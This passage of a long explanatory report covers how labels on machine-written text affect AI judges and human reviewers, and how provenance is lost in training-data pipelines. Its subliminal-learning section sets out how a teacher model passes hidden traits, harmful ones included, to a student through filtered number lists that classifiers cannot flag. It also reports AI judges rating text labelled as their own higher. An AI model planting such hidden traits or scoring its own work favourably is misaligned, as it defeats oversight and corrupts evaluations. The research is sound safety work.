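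Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher scores on average. The average effect fell to near zero when Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections. On every criterion, each of those two gave one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time. Individual models still varied a lot, so some may still favour their own selections.

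The researchers then paired selections of similar quality and added labels. Selections labeled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher than those labeled "another language model", whether or not the label was true. Truthful labels therefore created a self-preference that the blind scores didn't show. For full research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1.

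A label that separates human from machine text can have the opposite effect. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) gave people and 13 models pairs of passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau (in English translation) and one by GPT-4. They asked which passage better matched a given style. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

| Judges | No labels | Truthful labels | Swapped labels |
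|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Without labels, the models had no preference, but with truthful labels they chose the human version 70% of the time. This held when the labels were simply "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame can't explain it. But because these models started without a preference, the experiment can't show whether a truthful label would cancel the strong preference for machine-written product descriptions.

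The two experiments suggest that the labels "you wrote this" and "an AI wrote this" can shift the score a model gives in opposite directions, even though both may be true of the same text. This could matter in pipelines where software saves another agent's answer in the assistant role, which marks the text as the model's own. Neither experiment tested whether the assistant role has the same effect as an explicit label.

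A sensible arrangement hides the author's identity from the model that scores quality but gives it to the software that chooses the judge and counts the sources. Hiding the author won't remove a preference for machine-like style. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reduced models' preference for résumés they had written over human-written ones by 17% to 63% with simple measures, such as telling them to ignore a résumé's origin and judge only its substance.

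### How labels change human review

Labels that disclose AI use often make people trust a text less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 people, that found this effect. But in *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts trusted research summaries more when a label disclosed AI involvement. Without a label, they spent some of their attention looking for "AI-words" such as "delve".

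The Debrief reports an experiment in which 433 people rated posts on topics such as food safety and heart health. Labeling posts as AI-generated made accurate ones seem less credible and often made false ones seem more credible. This is unfair to anyone who used AI to write something true, and it doesn't protect readers because the distrust doesn't fall mainly on bad text.

A truthful label can also make people less critical. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. People with AI assistance had written all the comments, but participants saw different labels:

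| Label | Average rating of comments with a logical fallacy |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance (true) | 3.37 |

Fallacious comments were rated almost a full point more logical when correctly labeled "human" than when unlabeled. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label, so the "human" label mainly raised the ratings of fallacious ones.

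Labels also affect how readers judge the unlabelled texts around them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research in which warnings on some items made the remaining items seem more credible, even after people had learned how the labelling worked. Since platforms label AI content inconsistently, readers may well assume a human wrote an unlabelled machine-written page.

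Readers can also scrutinize a text more without trusting it less. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Both disclosures led readers to check sources more often, but only the detailed one reduced trust. If the result holds in larger studies, a short label could be the better choice. It may not change what readers believe, though, since *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labelled messages were as persuasive as unlabelled ones.

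Programmers say they are stricter with machine-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 people who review proposed changes to software. 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes, and 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change if doubts remained, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Behaviour may differ from what people report. The paper also cites an experiment with 385 developers in which the authorship label had no statistically supported effect on whether they accepted a change.

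Eye tracking suggests one reason for the difference. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software engineers reviewed human-written code, parts of which were falsely labelled as the work of a named AI tool. The engineers looked at the labelled parts for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough inspection. The study didn't measure how many faults they found. The labels also included an invented prompt, which 14 of the engineers used in their review, for instance to check whether the code met its requirements. Reviewers may therefore find a record of the prompt more useful than just knowing that a model wrote the code.

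### When the text crosses company boundaries

Rahman and colleagues found that unclear ownership was twice as likely to make reviewers pause over AI-written code as over human code (29.3% versus 14.6%). Reviewers want to know who can answer for a change. Someone can usually find this out within one company, but it is much harder when a text passes between companies.

Suppose a heat-pump manufacturer's agent reads the heating report and writes a sales forecast, and a distributor's agent orders stock based on the forecast. Sales grow by only 7%, leaving the distributor with a warehouse of unsold pumps. An investigator who has only the forecast can't answer these questions:

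- **Where did the 12% come from?** The heating company may have supplied it, or the manufacturer's model may have made it up.
- **Which system wrote the forecast?** Without the model's version and instructions, the investigator can't rerun the step or check whether the model has a known fault.
- **What did each company know?** If the heating company mentioned the survey of 400 installers and the manufacturer's agent left it out, the manufacturer bears more of the blame.
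- **Did a person approve the figure?** Someone may have checked the survey, or only the spelling.
- **Who else received it?** Other distributors may be about to make the same mistake, and nobody knows whom to warn.

A regulator could demand each company's logs, but would first have to work out which companies to ask. The logs would also need a shared identifier, or a hash of each message, so that the regulator could check that each company received what the previous one sent. Even then, finding the decisive mistake would be difficult, because current methods often pick the wrong step in a log. The regulator could not answer any of the five questions from a mark that identifies the forecast as AI-generated.

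### The case for judging only the content

Some people argue that reviewers should ignore authorship and check a text's content, since a true sentence is true whoever wrote it. The experiments on labels strongly support this view, because in several of them information about the author made judgements worse.

The argument holds best for claims that a reviewer can check directly, such as a calculation or a quotation. The three main models that Nahar and colleagues tested rated fallacies similarly under every authorship label, which suggests that authorship affects AI judges less when they assess logic. The contrast with literary style is consistent with this finding, since style has no correct answer to check against.

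Tested code is another good case, provided the tests are independent. If the same agent wrote the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding, so passing the tests is weak evidence that the code is correct. The reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey seem to recognise this. They were less likely to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence for AI-written changes than for human ones, and 55.2% said working through the critical cases themselves would be enough for AI-written changes, compared with 28.5% for human changes.

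Checking the content also takes time and often requires a record of where a claim came from. The editor can check "sales rose 12%" against the trade association's page only if she can find the page. For a claim like this, the advice to judge the content supports keeping lineage, but not labelling the text as machine-written.

The argument fails for testimony, meaning claims that people accept because of what the speaker saw or did. A language model can write "we phoned three installers, and they confirmed the figure" without anyone phoning them, and careful reading can't show whether anyone made the calls. A reader needs to know who claims to have made them and whether a call log exists.

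Judging reports by their content alone doesn't work for assessing consensus. If five reports agree, a reviewer could check the wording of each and find nothing wrong, but the weight of their agreement depends on where they came from. The content may not reveal its origin, especially after several models have paraphrased it.

Instructions are different again, because they are neither true nor false. An agent that receives the message "cancel the order for 200 heat pumps" can consider whether cancelling makes sense, but whether it should obey depends on who sent the message and what authority they have. Whether a machine wrote the message matters less, since another agent may be passing on a manager's decision, and a human stranger has no right to cancel the order.

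## Machine-written text in training data

Developers who train a model on billions of web pages can't ask every publisher where its text came from, so they have to rely on whatever record reaches the training set with the text. That record is usually very small, because the software that prepares training data keeps a page's words and discards most of what surrounds them.

### From a web page to training text

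Suppose the company has fixed its pipeline. Its web page now links to the trade association's survey and has two labels, one in the code and one that readers can see:

```html
<head>
  <meta name="published" content="2026-09-14">
  <meta name="written-by" content="model-a">
</head>
<body>
  <p>Heat-pump sales rose 12% last year, according to
     <a href="/survey">a recent survey</a>.</p>
  <footer>AI wrote this page. An editor reviewed it.</footer>
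</body>
```

Common Crawl copies the page. According to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, the archive has a WARC record with the full HTML and a WET file with only the text. Many developers start from the WARC record and run their own extraction program. A popular one is Trafilatura, which Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, describe as isolating the main text and removing menus, headers and footers. With typical settings, the page comes out like this:

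| Information | WARC record | WET file | Trafilatura's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heat-pump sales rose 12% last year" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Link to the survey | Yes | Only the words "a recent survey" | Only the words "a recent survey" |
| Visible AI label in the footer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Date and model name in the code | Yes | No | No |

The extraction program is meant to remove boilerplate, such as cookie notices, so that a model doesn't learn from millions of copies of it. An AI label in a footer looks much like this boilerplate, so the program removes it too.

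The next step is deduplication. FineWeb, a large open training set made from Common Crawl, does this by comparing the five-word sequences in two pages. The pages' similarity, s, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. FineWeb computes 112 hashes of each page, in 14 groups of 8, and treats two pages as duplicates if every hash in at least one group matches. Each hash matches with probability s, so the chance of marking a pair as duplicates is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. This chance is 77% when s is 0.75 and 5% when s is 0.5.

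Deduplication therefore removes reposts of the heating report but not paraphrases of it, since changing every fifth word is enough to leave two pages with no five-word runs in common. If another site has reposted the report without the link and the labels, the software may well keep the repost and remove the original, because it compares only the words.

Quality filters come last. Some apply simple rules, such as a minimum length, and others use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) note in *SynthSentry* that perplexity filters are already standard for large collections, and that machine-written text tends to be unusually predictable to other models. A filter that keeps the most predictable text could therefore unintentionally increase the machine-written share.

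FineWeb keeps each page's address and crawl date, so a developer could go back to the WARC record and look for a label. This would cost little compared with training a model. But most pages probably have no label. Even publication dates, which are much older and more useful to publishers than AI labels, appear in the code of only 10% to 15% of the pages Pew Research Center sampled.

### Whether dataset documentation has a field for authorship

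Several groups have tried to standardise what developers record about a dataset. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023, tracing their sources, creators and licences. Its records include a field for any models that generated the data. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published standards that cover how a dataset was produced and include "machine-generated" as an example. Croissant, a format from the industry group MLCommons, describes a dataset's files and columns so that software can load them. Its 2024 version had no required field for machine authorship, although an extension let developers list the tools that had annotated the data automatically.

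These formats work best for a dataset with one origin, such as 10,000 maths problems written by a named model. A web crawl has billions of origins. "Collected by web scraping" would be an accurate answer for the whole collection, but the next developer would learn nothing from it about the heating report.

Croissant could support better records of authorship, because a dataset's creator can define and describe a column for each page's author. The format can't supply the values, so someone would have to save the labels before extraction removes them. Two developers might also give the same information different names. The request to Semantic Kernel's developers was meant to solve that problem for function results.

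### How much new web text is machine-written

Without labels, researchers have to use detectors to estimate how much text is machine-written. The estimates vary a lot, partly because some cover only new pages and others cover everything a crawler finds.

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* has the highest figure. Graphite, the marketing firm where Druck and Smith work, took 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl with publication dates between January 2020 and March 2026, and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. Dolezal and colleagues took the oldest copy of each page saved in the Internet Archive, extracted its longest paragraph and ran a detector on that. For the Pew study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls.

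| Study | What it counts | Period | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | About 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages in English only | August 2026 | 32.8% |

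Graphite counts an article if most of it appears machine-written, while the other studies also count AI-edited text. Its figure is probably higher because it covers only articles and listicles, which companies publish in bulk to attract search traffic. In Graphite's tests, its detectors flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed up to 2% on average of 6,000 articles by three current models. But Graphite didn't test AI drafts that a person had rewritten, which are harder to classify.

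Graphite also found that the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. This is consistent with the rapid growth that Visokay and colleagues found across all pages. If half of new pages are machine-written and a quarter of existing ones are, each month's new pages raise the overall share.

The last two rows are harder to reconcile. Both studies used Common Crawl and the same open detector, called Open Pangram, and their crawls were only weeks apart. Visokay and colleagues correct for the detector's mistakes, which Bestvater and colleagues don't, so it is worth checking whether that explains the gap. The usual correction is:

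true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The detector used by Bestvater and colleagues flagged 10% of pages, compared with about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. On one benchmark, it caught 72% of machine-written English texts. With these numbers, the formula gives (10 − 1)/(72 − 1), or about 13%, still far below 32.8%.

The remaining gap probably comes from differences in what the two teams counted. They set different thresholds for flagging a page, and a lower threshold flags more lightly edited text. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removes many pages that nobody would use a chatbot to write. For English pages as a whole, the evidence supports a machine-written share of roughly a tenth to a third. The estimates for new pages agree more closely, at between a third and a half.

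The share of machine-written text also varies by type of site. Visokay and colleagues put it at 29.5% for .com pages but only about 6% for .edu and .gov pages. It was 27.5% on the sites that other sites link to least, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most central ones. A developer who favours well-connected sites will therefore collect less machine-written text, even without a detector.

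### Detectors as filters

A detector can be accurate enough to estimate the share of machine-written pages but still filter them poorly, because researchers can correct an estimate for the detector's average errors, but filtering requires a decision about each page. Among pages from before 2022, when hardly any could have been machine-written, Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of those only in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language.

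The table applies those rates to a million pages of each kind, using Visokay and colleagues' estimates of the machine-written share and assuming that the detector catches 72% of machine-written pages in both groups:

| | English-only pages | Bilingual pages |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written pages removed | 236,000 | 145,000 |
| Human-written pages removed | 30,000 | 227,000 |
| Machine-written share before filtering | 32.8% | 20.2% |
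| Machine-written share after filtering | 12.5% | 9.0% |

Filtering the English-only pages might be worthwhile, but most of what the filter removes from the bilingual pages is human writing. The false alarms cluster on particular sites, so filtering could remove some sites from the training set almost entirely. This clustering suggests that the detector is reacting to page templates. In languages other than English, the detector caught only 36% of machine-written text.

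A better detector reduces these problems. Pangram 4, a commercial model from the same company, flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022 and caught 71% of the non-English texts. But the company charges by the word, so Visokay and colleagues didn't run it on their full sample of five million pages, and a training set can contain billions of pages.

Filtering by crawl date takes much less work. Pages that Common Crawl saved before 2022 are almost all human-written, whatever their language. Using only those pages excludes everything people have written since, so this filter suits a reference collection better than a model that needs to know about recent events.

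Myakala and colleagues use such a reference collection in SynthSentry, which scores a whole batch of documents instead of judging each one. It measures three things that should be lower in machine-written text: vocabulary variety, the number of rare phrases, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It then combines these measures into one score for how far the batch is from the reference collection. If the measures were unrelated and the batch was 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations from normal, the score would be √(2² + 1² + 2²), or 3. The actual formula also adjusts for measures that tend to move together, so that it doesn't count the same evidence twice.

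The advantage of this approach is that it needs no labelled examples and no access to the model that wrote the text. So far the evidence for it is thin:

- On batches that mixed clean sentences with repetitive ones the researchers had written themselves, the combined score had a correlation of 0.93 with the true mix. Vocabulary alone reached 0.97.
- Setting the threshold from a handful of reference documents flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic batches when the target was 5%. Using a separate set of 100 documents brought this down to about 4%. Most of the "clean" documents came from templates, not from real lawyers or doctors.
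- Running the three models on an ordinary processor took between about 3,700 and 7,000 hours per billion tokens. Graphics chips would be faster, but Myakala and colleagues didn't have any to test.

Removing suspicious batches of text also failed to improve a model. Myakala and colleagues hid eight invented facts in a small collection of mostly machine-written or repetitive text, then trained a model on what remained after different amounts of filtering. The model learned nearly all the facts without any filtering, which left little room to improve. When they removed three quarters of the collection, the model learned fewer facts because the filter had started deleting the documents that contained them.

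### Source and usefulness are separate questions

Even a filter that identified sources perfectly might not choose the best training data. In October 2026, Armstrong, who works at Ericsson, tested both how well classifiers identify sources and whether doing so helps choose training data. Classifiers that identified the model behind almost every original text often picked the wrong model after the text was rewritten.

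Letting the classifier decline to answer helped with paraphrases, where it gave a single wrong name for only 0.3% of texts, but after the change of style it confidently gave a wrong name for 41%. This is a serious problem for a training set because a wrong label in a "written by" column looks exactly like a right one. Training the classifier on rewritten text raised its accuracy above 99%, but only for the kinds of rewriting included in that training.

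Armstrong then tested whether information about the source helps to choose training data. A small Qwen model wrote 160 texts about financial risk. One rule kept the 80 texts that a source classifier found hardest to attribute to a known model, and another kept the 80 that a separate model found most predictable. The Qwen model trained on the selected texts and wrote 160 more, for three rounds in all. After each round, Armstrong measured the model's perplexity on human-written paragraphs, where a higher number is worse:

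| Rule for choosing texts | Average rise in perplexity per round |
|---|---|
| Hardest to attribute | 7.37 |
| Most predictable | 7.54 |
| Random | 7.39 |

Fewer than half of the texts chosen by the two main rules were the same, yet the models got worse at about the same rate. With five runs for each of these rules, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point per round, so it can't establish that the rules are equally good. It is also weak evidence about filtering a web crawl, because every candidate text was machine-written. Still, it gives developers a reason not to assume that a provenance score measures quality. They may need to know a text's source for other reasons, such as licensing or safety, and those depend on what a model can pick up from another model's text.

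### Watermarks and names that pass into a new model

A model can pick up a watermark from its training data. If a watermarked model chose "strongly" after "heat-pump sales grew" more often than it otherwise would, a model trained on its text will learn a slight preference for "strongly" in the same place. Its own output will contain a faint version of the pattern, even though it never had the watermarking key.

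Sander and colleagues called this effect radioactivity in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). They trained existing models further on a mix of watermarked and ordinary text, then used the key to look for the pattern. When they had access to the new model's parameters, they could detect it even if only 5% of the training text was watermarked. A signal that strong would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

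A trace this faint would be undetectable in a single page. Suppose the new model picks green words 51% of the time instead of 50%. The green-list watermark score for a text of T tokens would then be 0.02 × √T, so reaching the threshold of 4 would take 40,000 tokens. An investigator who can run the model can easily generate that many.

Radioactivity could therefore let Anthropic or Google show that somebody had trained a model on their models' output, but it couldn't identify which training documents contained that output. Detecting it also requires the provider's key, and should be much harder in a model trained on a whole web crawl, where any one company's watermarked text is a small part of the total.

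Names can also pass from one model to another. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li et al., 2024) reports similar confusion in 7 of 27 models.

The name a model gives for itself is poor evidence of its lineage. A model that identifies itself as ChatGPT could have learned the phrase from the many ChatGPT conversations copied onto the web. Li and colleagues compared models' outputs and concluded that such misidentifications were hallucinations, not signs that one model was a copy of another. A developer who did copy a competitor can also hide it by training the model to give the right name.

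### Subliminal learning

A watermark is at least a pattern that someone put there and can look for. Cloud, Le and colleagues found a stranger kind of inheritance, which they described in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They call it subliminal learning. A typical experiment works like this:

1. The researchers give a model a trait, for example by telling it in its instructions that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
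2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers. Its prompts don't mention owls.
3. A filter removes any answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

In the best-known example, a small version of GPT-4.1 chose owls about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted harmful behaviour this way, and found the effect in code and written reasoning as well as numbers. The effect didn't appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

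A short calculation helps to explain why the base model matters. It is a simplified version of a result that Cloud and colleagues proved:

1. The teacher and student start with the same parameters. A small training step changes the teacher's parameters by Δ and gives it the trait.
2. The teacher's answers to the number prompts change by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output responds to each parameter.
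3. The student takes a small step to imitate those answers. If training minimises the squared error, this step is proportional to JᵀJΔ.
4. Multiplying the two steps together shows how far they point the same way. The result is ΔᵀJᵀJΔ, which equals |JΔ|² and can't be negative.

The student's first step therefore can't move it away from the trait, whatever the prompts are about. A different base model would have a different J, so the last line would no longer hold. The result covers only one small step, so it shows that subliminal learning is possible but doesn't predict how strong it will be.

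The strength of subliminal learning varies greatly. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and added actors, politicians and chess moves. They trained each student on 10,000 examples and compared it with a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. The strongest result came from a Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump. It named Trump in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the other student.

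The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral. Even in Qwen, training on numbers from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers made the student less likely to name those animals. Chess moves transmitted traits less strongly than numbers did. Single digits transmitted traits more strongly than three-digit numbers, although Van der Weijden and colleagues had expected the opposite because single digits leave less room for a hidden signal.

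Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a common shortcut for fine-tuning that leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how complex the change can be. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect was weak or absent at very low or very high ranks, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

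It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. The table shows how often a Qwen student mentioned wolves after training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. The figure before training was 8.9%.

| System prompt during training | System prompt during the test | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | The same | 50.4% |
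| "You are Qwen…" | None | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | The same | 95.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 0.7% |

Given these results, subliminal learning seems unlikely to spread far through the open web, because developers who train a new model on a crawl normally train all its parameters, and the text comes from many models and people. The risk seems higher in fine-tuning, where developers often use LoRA, start the teacher and student from the same model, and keep the same system prompt throughout. The effect is strongest under these conditions, and a test with a different prompt could then miss a trait that appears in normal use.

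A content filter offers little protection because the text contains nothing for it to flag. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A more sophisticated classifier might do better. Nief and colleagues describe earlier work that removed the effect by ignoring the tokens on which the teacher and student would have made different predictions, but finding those tokens requires access to the teacher.

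So a filter can't replace a record of which model produced the data. With that record, a developer could choose a teacher with a different base model, or find and remove the data if the teacher later turned out to have a harmful trait. The label "AI-generated" wouldn't allow either, and even the model's name may not be enough. In these two sets of experiments, the teacher with the trait and the one without it were the same model with different instructions, so a useful record has to include the instructions too. Web pages will rarely include this much detail. Developers who generate their own training data already have this information when they run the teacher, and only need to save it with the examples.

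## Model collapse and whether authorship labels prevent it

Model collapse builds up over several rounds of training, whereas subliminal learning takes only one. Each model learns from text that earlier models wrote and adds errors of its own. The best-known paper on collapse ends with the question of how to track machine-written text on the web. It is unclear whether tracking that text would prevent collapse.

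### Why rare cases vanish first

A bell curve is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a program does the following:

1. It draws n numbers from a normal distribution.
2. It fits a new normal distribution to them, using their mean and variance.
3. It draws n numbers from the new distribution and fits again.

Each fit is one generation. The standard (maximum-likelihood) variance is calculated from the numbers' distances to their own mean, which are on average slightly smaller than their distances to the true mean. With n numbers per generation, the estimated variance is therefore on average 1 − 1/n times the true one, and after t generations the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵗ times the original. After 100 generations, that is 37% of the original with 100 numbers per generation and 99% with 10,000.

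Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the variance estimate but doesn't prevent the collapse. The expected variance then stays at 100% of the original, but only because a few runs end up with a very large variance. In a typical run with 100 numbers per generation, the variance still falls to about 36% of the original after 100 generations. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that even with the corrected formula, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 if the sample size stays fixed.

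Extreme values disappear much faster than moderate ones. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean doesn't change, values at least one original standard deviation from the mean become about three times rarer, while those at least three away become nearly 4,000 times rarer, going from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million.

Facts can disappear in the same way. Suppose one web page in 1,000 about heat pumps warns that salty air corrodes a certain part. A model that had learned the topic perfectly and wrote 1,000 new pages would have a 37% chance of leaving the warning out of all of them. If it did, a successor trained only on those pages couldn't recover the warning. A fact found on one page in 100 would almost certainly appear somewhere in the new pages.

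Shumailov and colleagues describe two sources of error besides sampling. A model may be too limited to represent the data, and training may not find the best version of the model. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, add that common ways of generating text favour likely words, so even a perfect model would produce too few unlikely ones.

### The original experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, which reduced its perplexity on such articles from 115 to 34. They then fed it the articles in blocks of 64 tokens and had it generate the next 64 tokens for each block, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation of the model on that dataset and repeated the process.

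When later generations of models got none of the original data, perplexity rose and then levelled off. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) puts the plateau at about 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity. When each generation also got a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor. Discouraging the models from repeating themselves roughly doubled perplexity.

The text samples are more alarming than the averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models also produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, and occasionally produced sequences the first model would never have produced.

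This experiment is close to a worst case. The model was tiny, its successors saw little or no original text, and the software used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so discards rare wording faster than ordinary sampling does. The experiment shows that a language model can collapse, but it is poor evidence of how quickly a model trained on a web crawl would do so.

### Replacing data or accumulating it

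Developers keep older web data when they train new models. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two approaches, one that replaces the training data in each generation and one that adds new synthetic data to all the earlier data.

They worked out the difference exactly for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from d inputs. Each generation adds T examples with noise of variance σ². A model trained on the original data alone has an expected error of σ²d/(T − d − 1). Later generations multiply that error by these factors:

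| Generation | Replace the data | Replace it with ever larger synthetic datasets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Under replacement, each generation adds the same amount of noise. Under accumulation, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data, so its noise moves the fitted model a tenth as far and adds a hundredth as much squared error. The factor is therefore 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

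The middle column matches the size of the accumulated dataset but uses only the latest model's output. Its error grows slowly but without limit, so having more data doesn't fully explain why accumulation works. Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), proves that simple models collapse unless the data grow fast enough or developers keep the earlier data. In the bell-curve example, samples of 100, 200, 300 and so on still lose all the variance eventually, though extremely slowly, while samples of 100, 400, 900 and so on keep about 98% of it forever.

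Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. Replacing the data raised the error, while accumulating it kept the error steady or reduced it. Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated pictures of faces. Its error still rose slowly, and the faces lost details such as glasses, a kind of loss that an average can hide.

The "real" data in the language experiment was TinyStories, a collection of children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. A filter that removed everything labelled "AI-generated" would therefore have deleted the data that prevented the collapse. The result supports keeping a good original dataset, but it can't show that the dataset has to be human-written.

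### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion about mixing real and synthetic data. They also studied linear regression, but asked what happens as one training set grows, not what happens over many generations. In the simplest case, the error is approximately:

σ²d/n + p²c²

Here n is the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the synthetic data differ from the real data. The first term shrinks as the developer collects more data, but the second doesn't, so the error eventually stops falling unless the synthetic share goes to zero.

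Dohmatob and colleagues warn that 1% of synthetic data can be enough for this. That is correct, but the size of the effect matters too. Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and there are 100 inputs:

| Synthetic share | Error that more data can't remove | Dataset size at which the two terms are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 examples |
| 10% | 0.01 | 10,000 examples |
| 30% | 0.09 | About 1,100 examples |

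At 1%, a developer with 10,000 examples would barely notice the problem, because the ordinary error would be 100 times larger. A language model is hard to place in this table because it has no obvious equivalent of the 100 inputs. Dohmatob and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on children's stories, and even the "real" stories had been written by another model. Synthetic data slowed the improvement from further training. The researchers expected a plateau but didn't report reaching one.

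Synthetic data often degraded larger models more than smaller ones in these experiments, although the theory predicts that this can reverse once a model is large enough relative to its dataset.

The two regression results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the synthetic data. Under accumulation, each synthetic batch comes from a model trained on all the earlier data, so larger batches make the synthetic data more accurate. In strong collapse, c² stays the same however much data the developer collects. The second assumption fits a web full of text from one flawed model, because crawling more pages won't correct the flaw.

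### Eight meanings of collapse

Some of the disagreement is about the word itself. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions:

| What researchers look at | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Average error | A catastrophic rise; any rise; a rise without limit over generations |
| Range of outputs | Variance falls towards zero; whole groups of data vanish or blend together; rare cases vanish; the model invents things absent from the real data |
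| Value of extra data | Error falls differently as the dataset grows |

Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same graph. In a 2023 experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called the rise collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the plateau as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

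In their bell-curve theorem, Shumailov and colleagues prove that the fitted curve drifts arbitrarily far from the original while its variance shrinks to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the shrinking variance doesn't cause the drift. The curve drifts because each refit shifts the mean by a random amount, and those shifts add up.

If a program repeatedly resamples a fixed list of possible outcomes, the expected number of generations until only one outcome is left is proportional to the dataset's size multiplied by its entropy, a measure of its variety. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, with internet-sized datasets, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But the warning on salty air could still disappear in the first generation.

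They conclude that average performance is unlikely to fail catastrophically, but that models will lose some rare data, and nobody knows how much or how quickly. They reached this view by giving more weight to studies with realistic conditions, including accumulation. Two of the four had also worked on the accumulation paper, so the choice of conditions favours their own earlier result. Still, there is good evidence that developers reuse old data. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) found overlapping datasets in successive versions of GPT and of Phi, Microsoft's family of small models.

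The theory is still unsettled in 2026. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) lists studies that found serious harm, little harm or some benefit from mixing in synthetic data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, and that adding a small, fixed share of human data isn't enough.

### Models that train on each other

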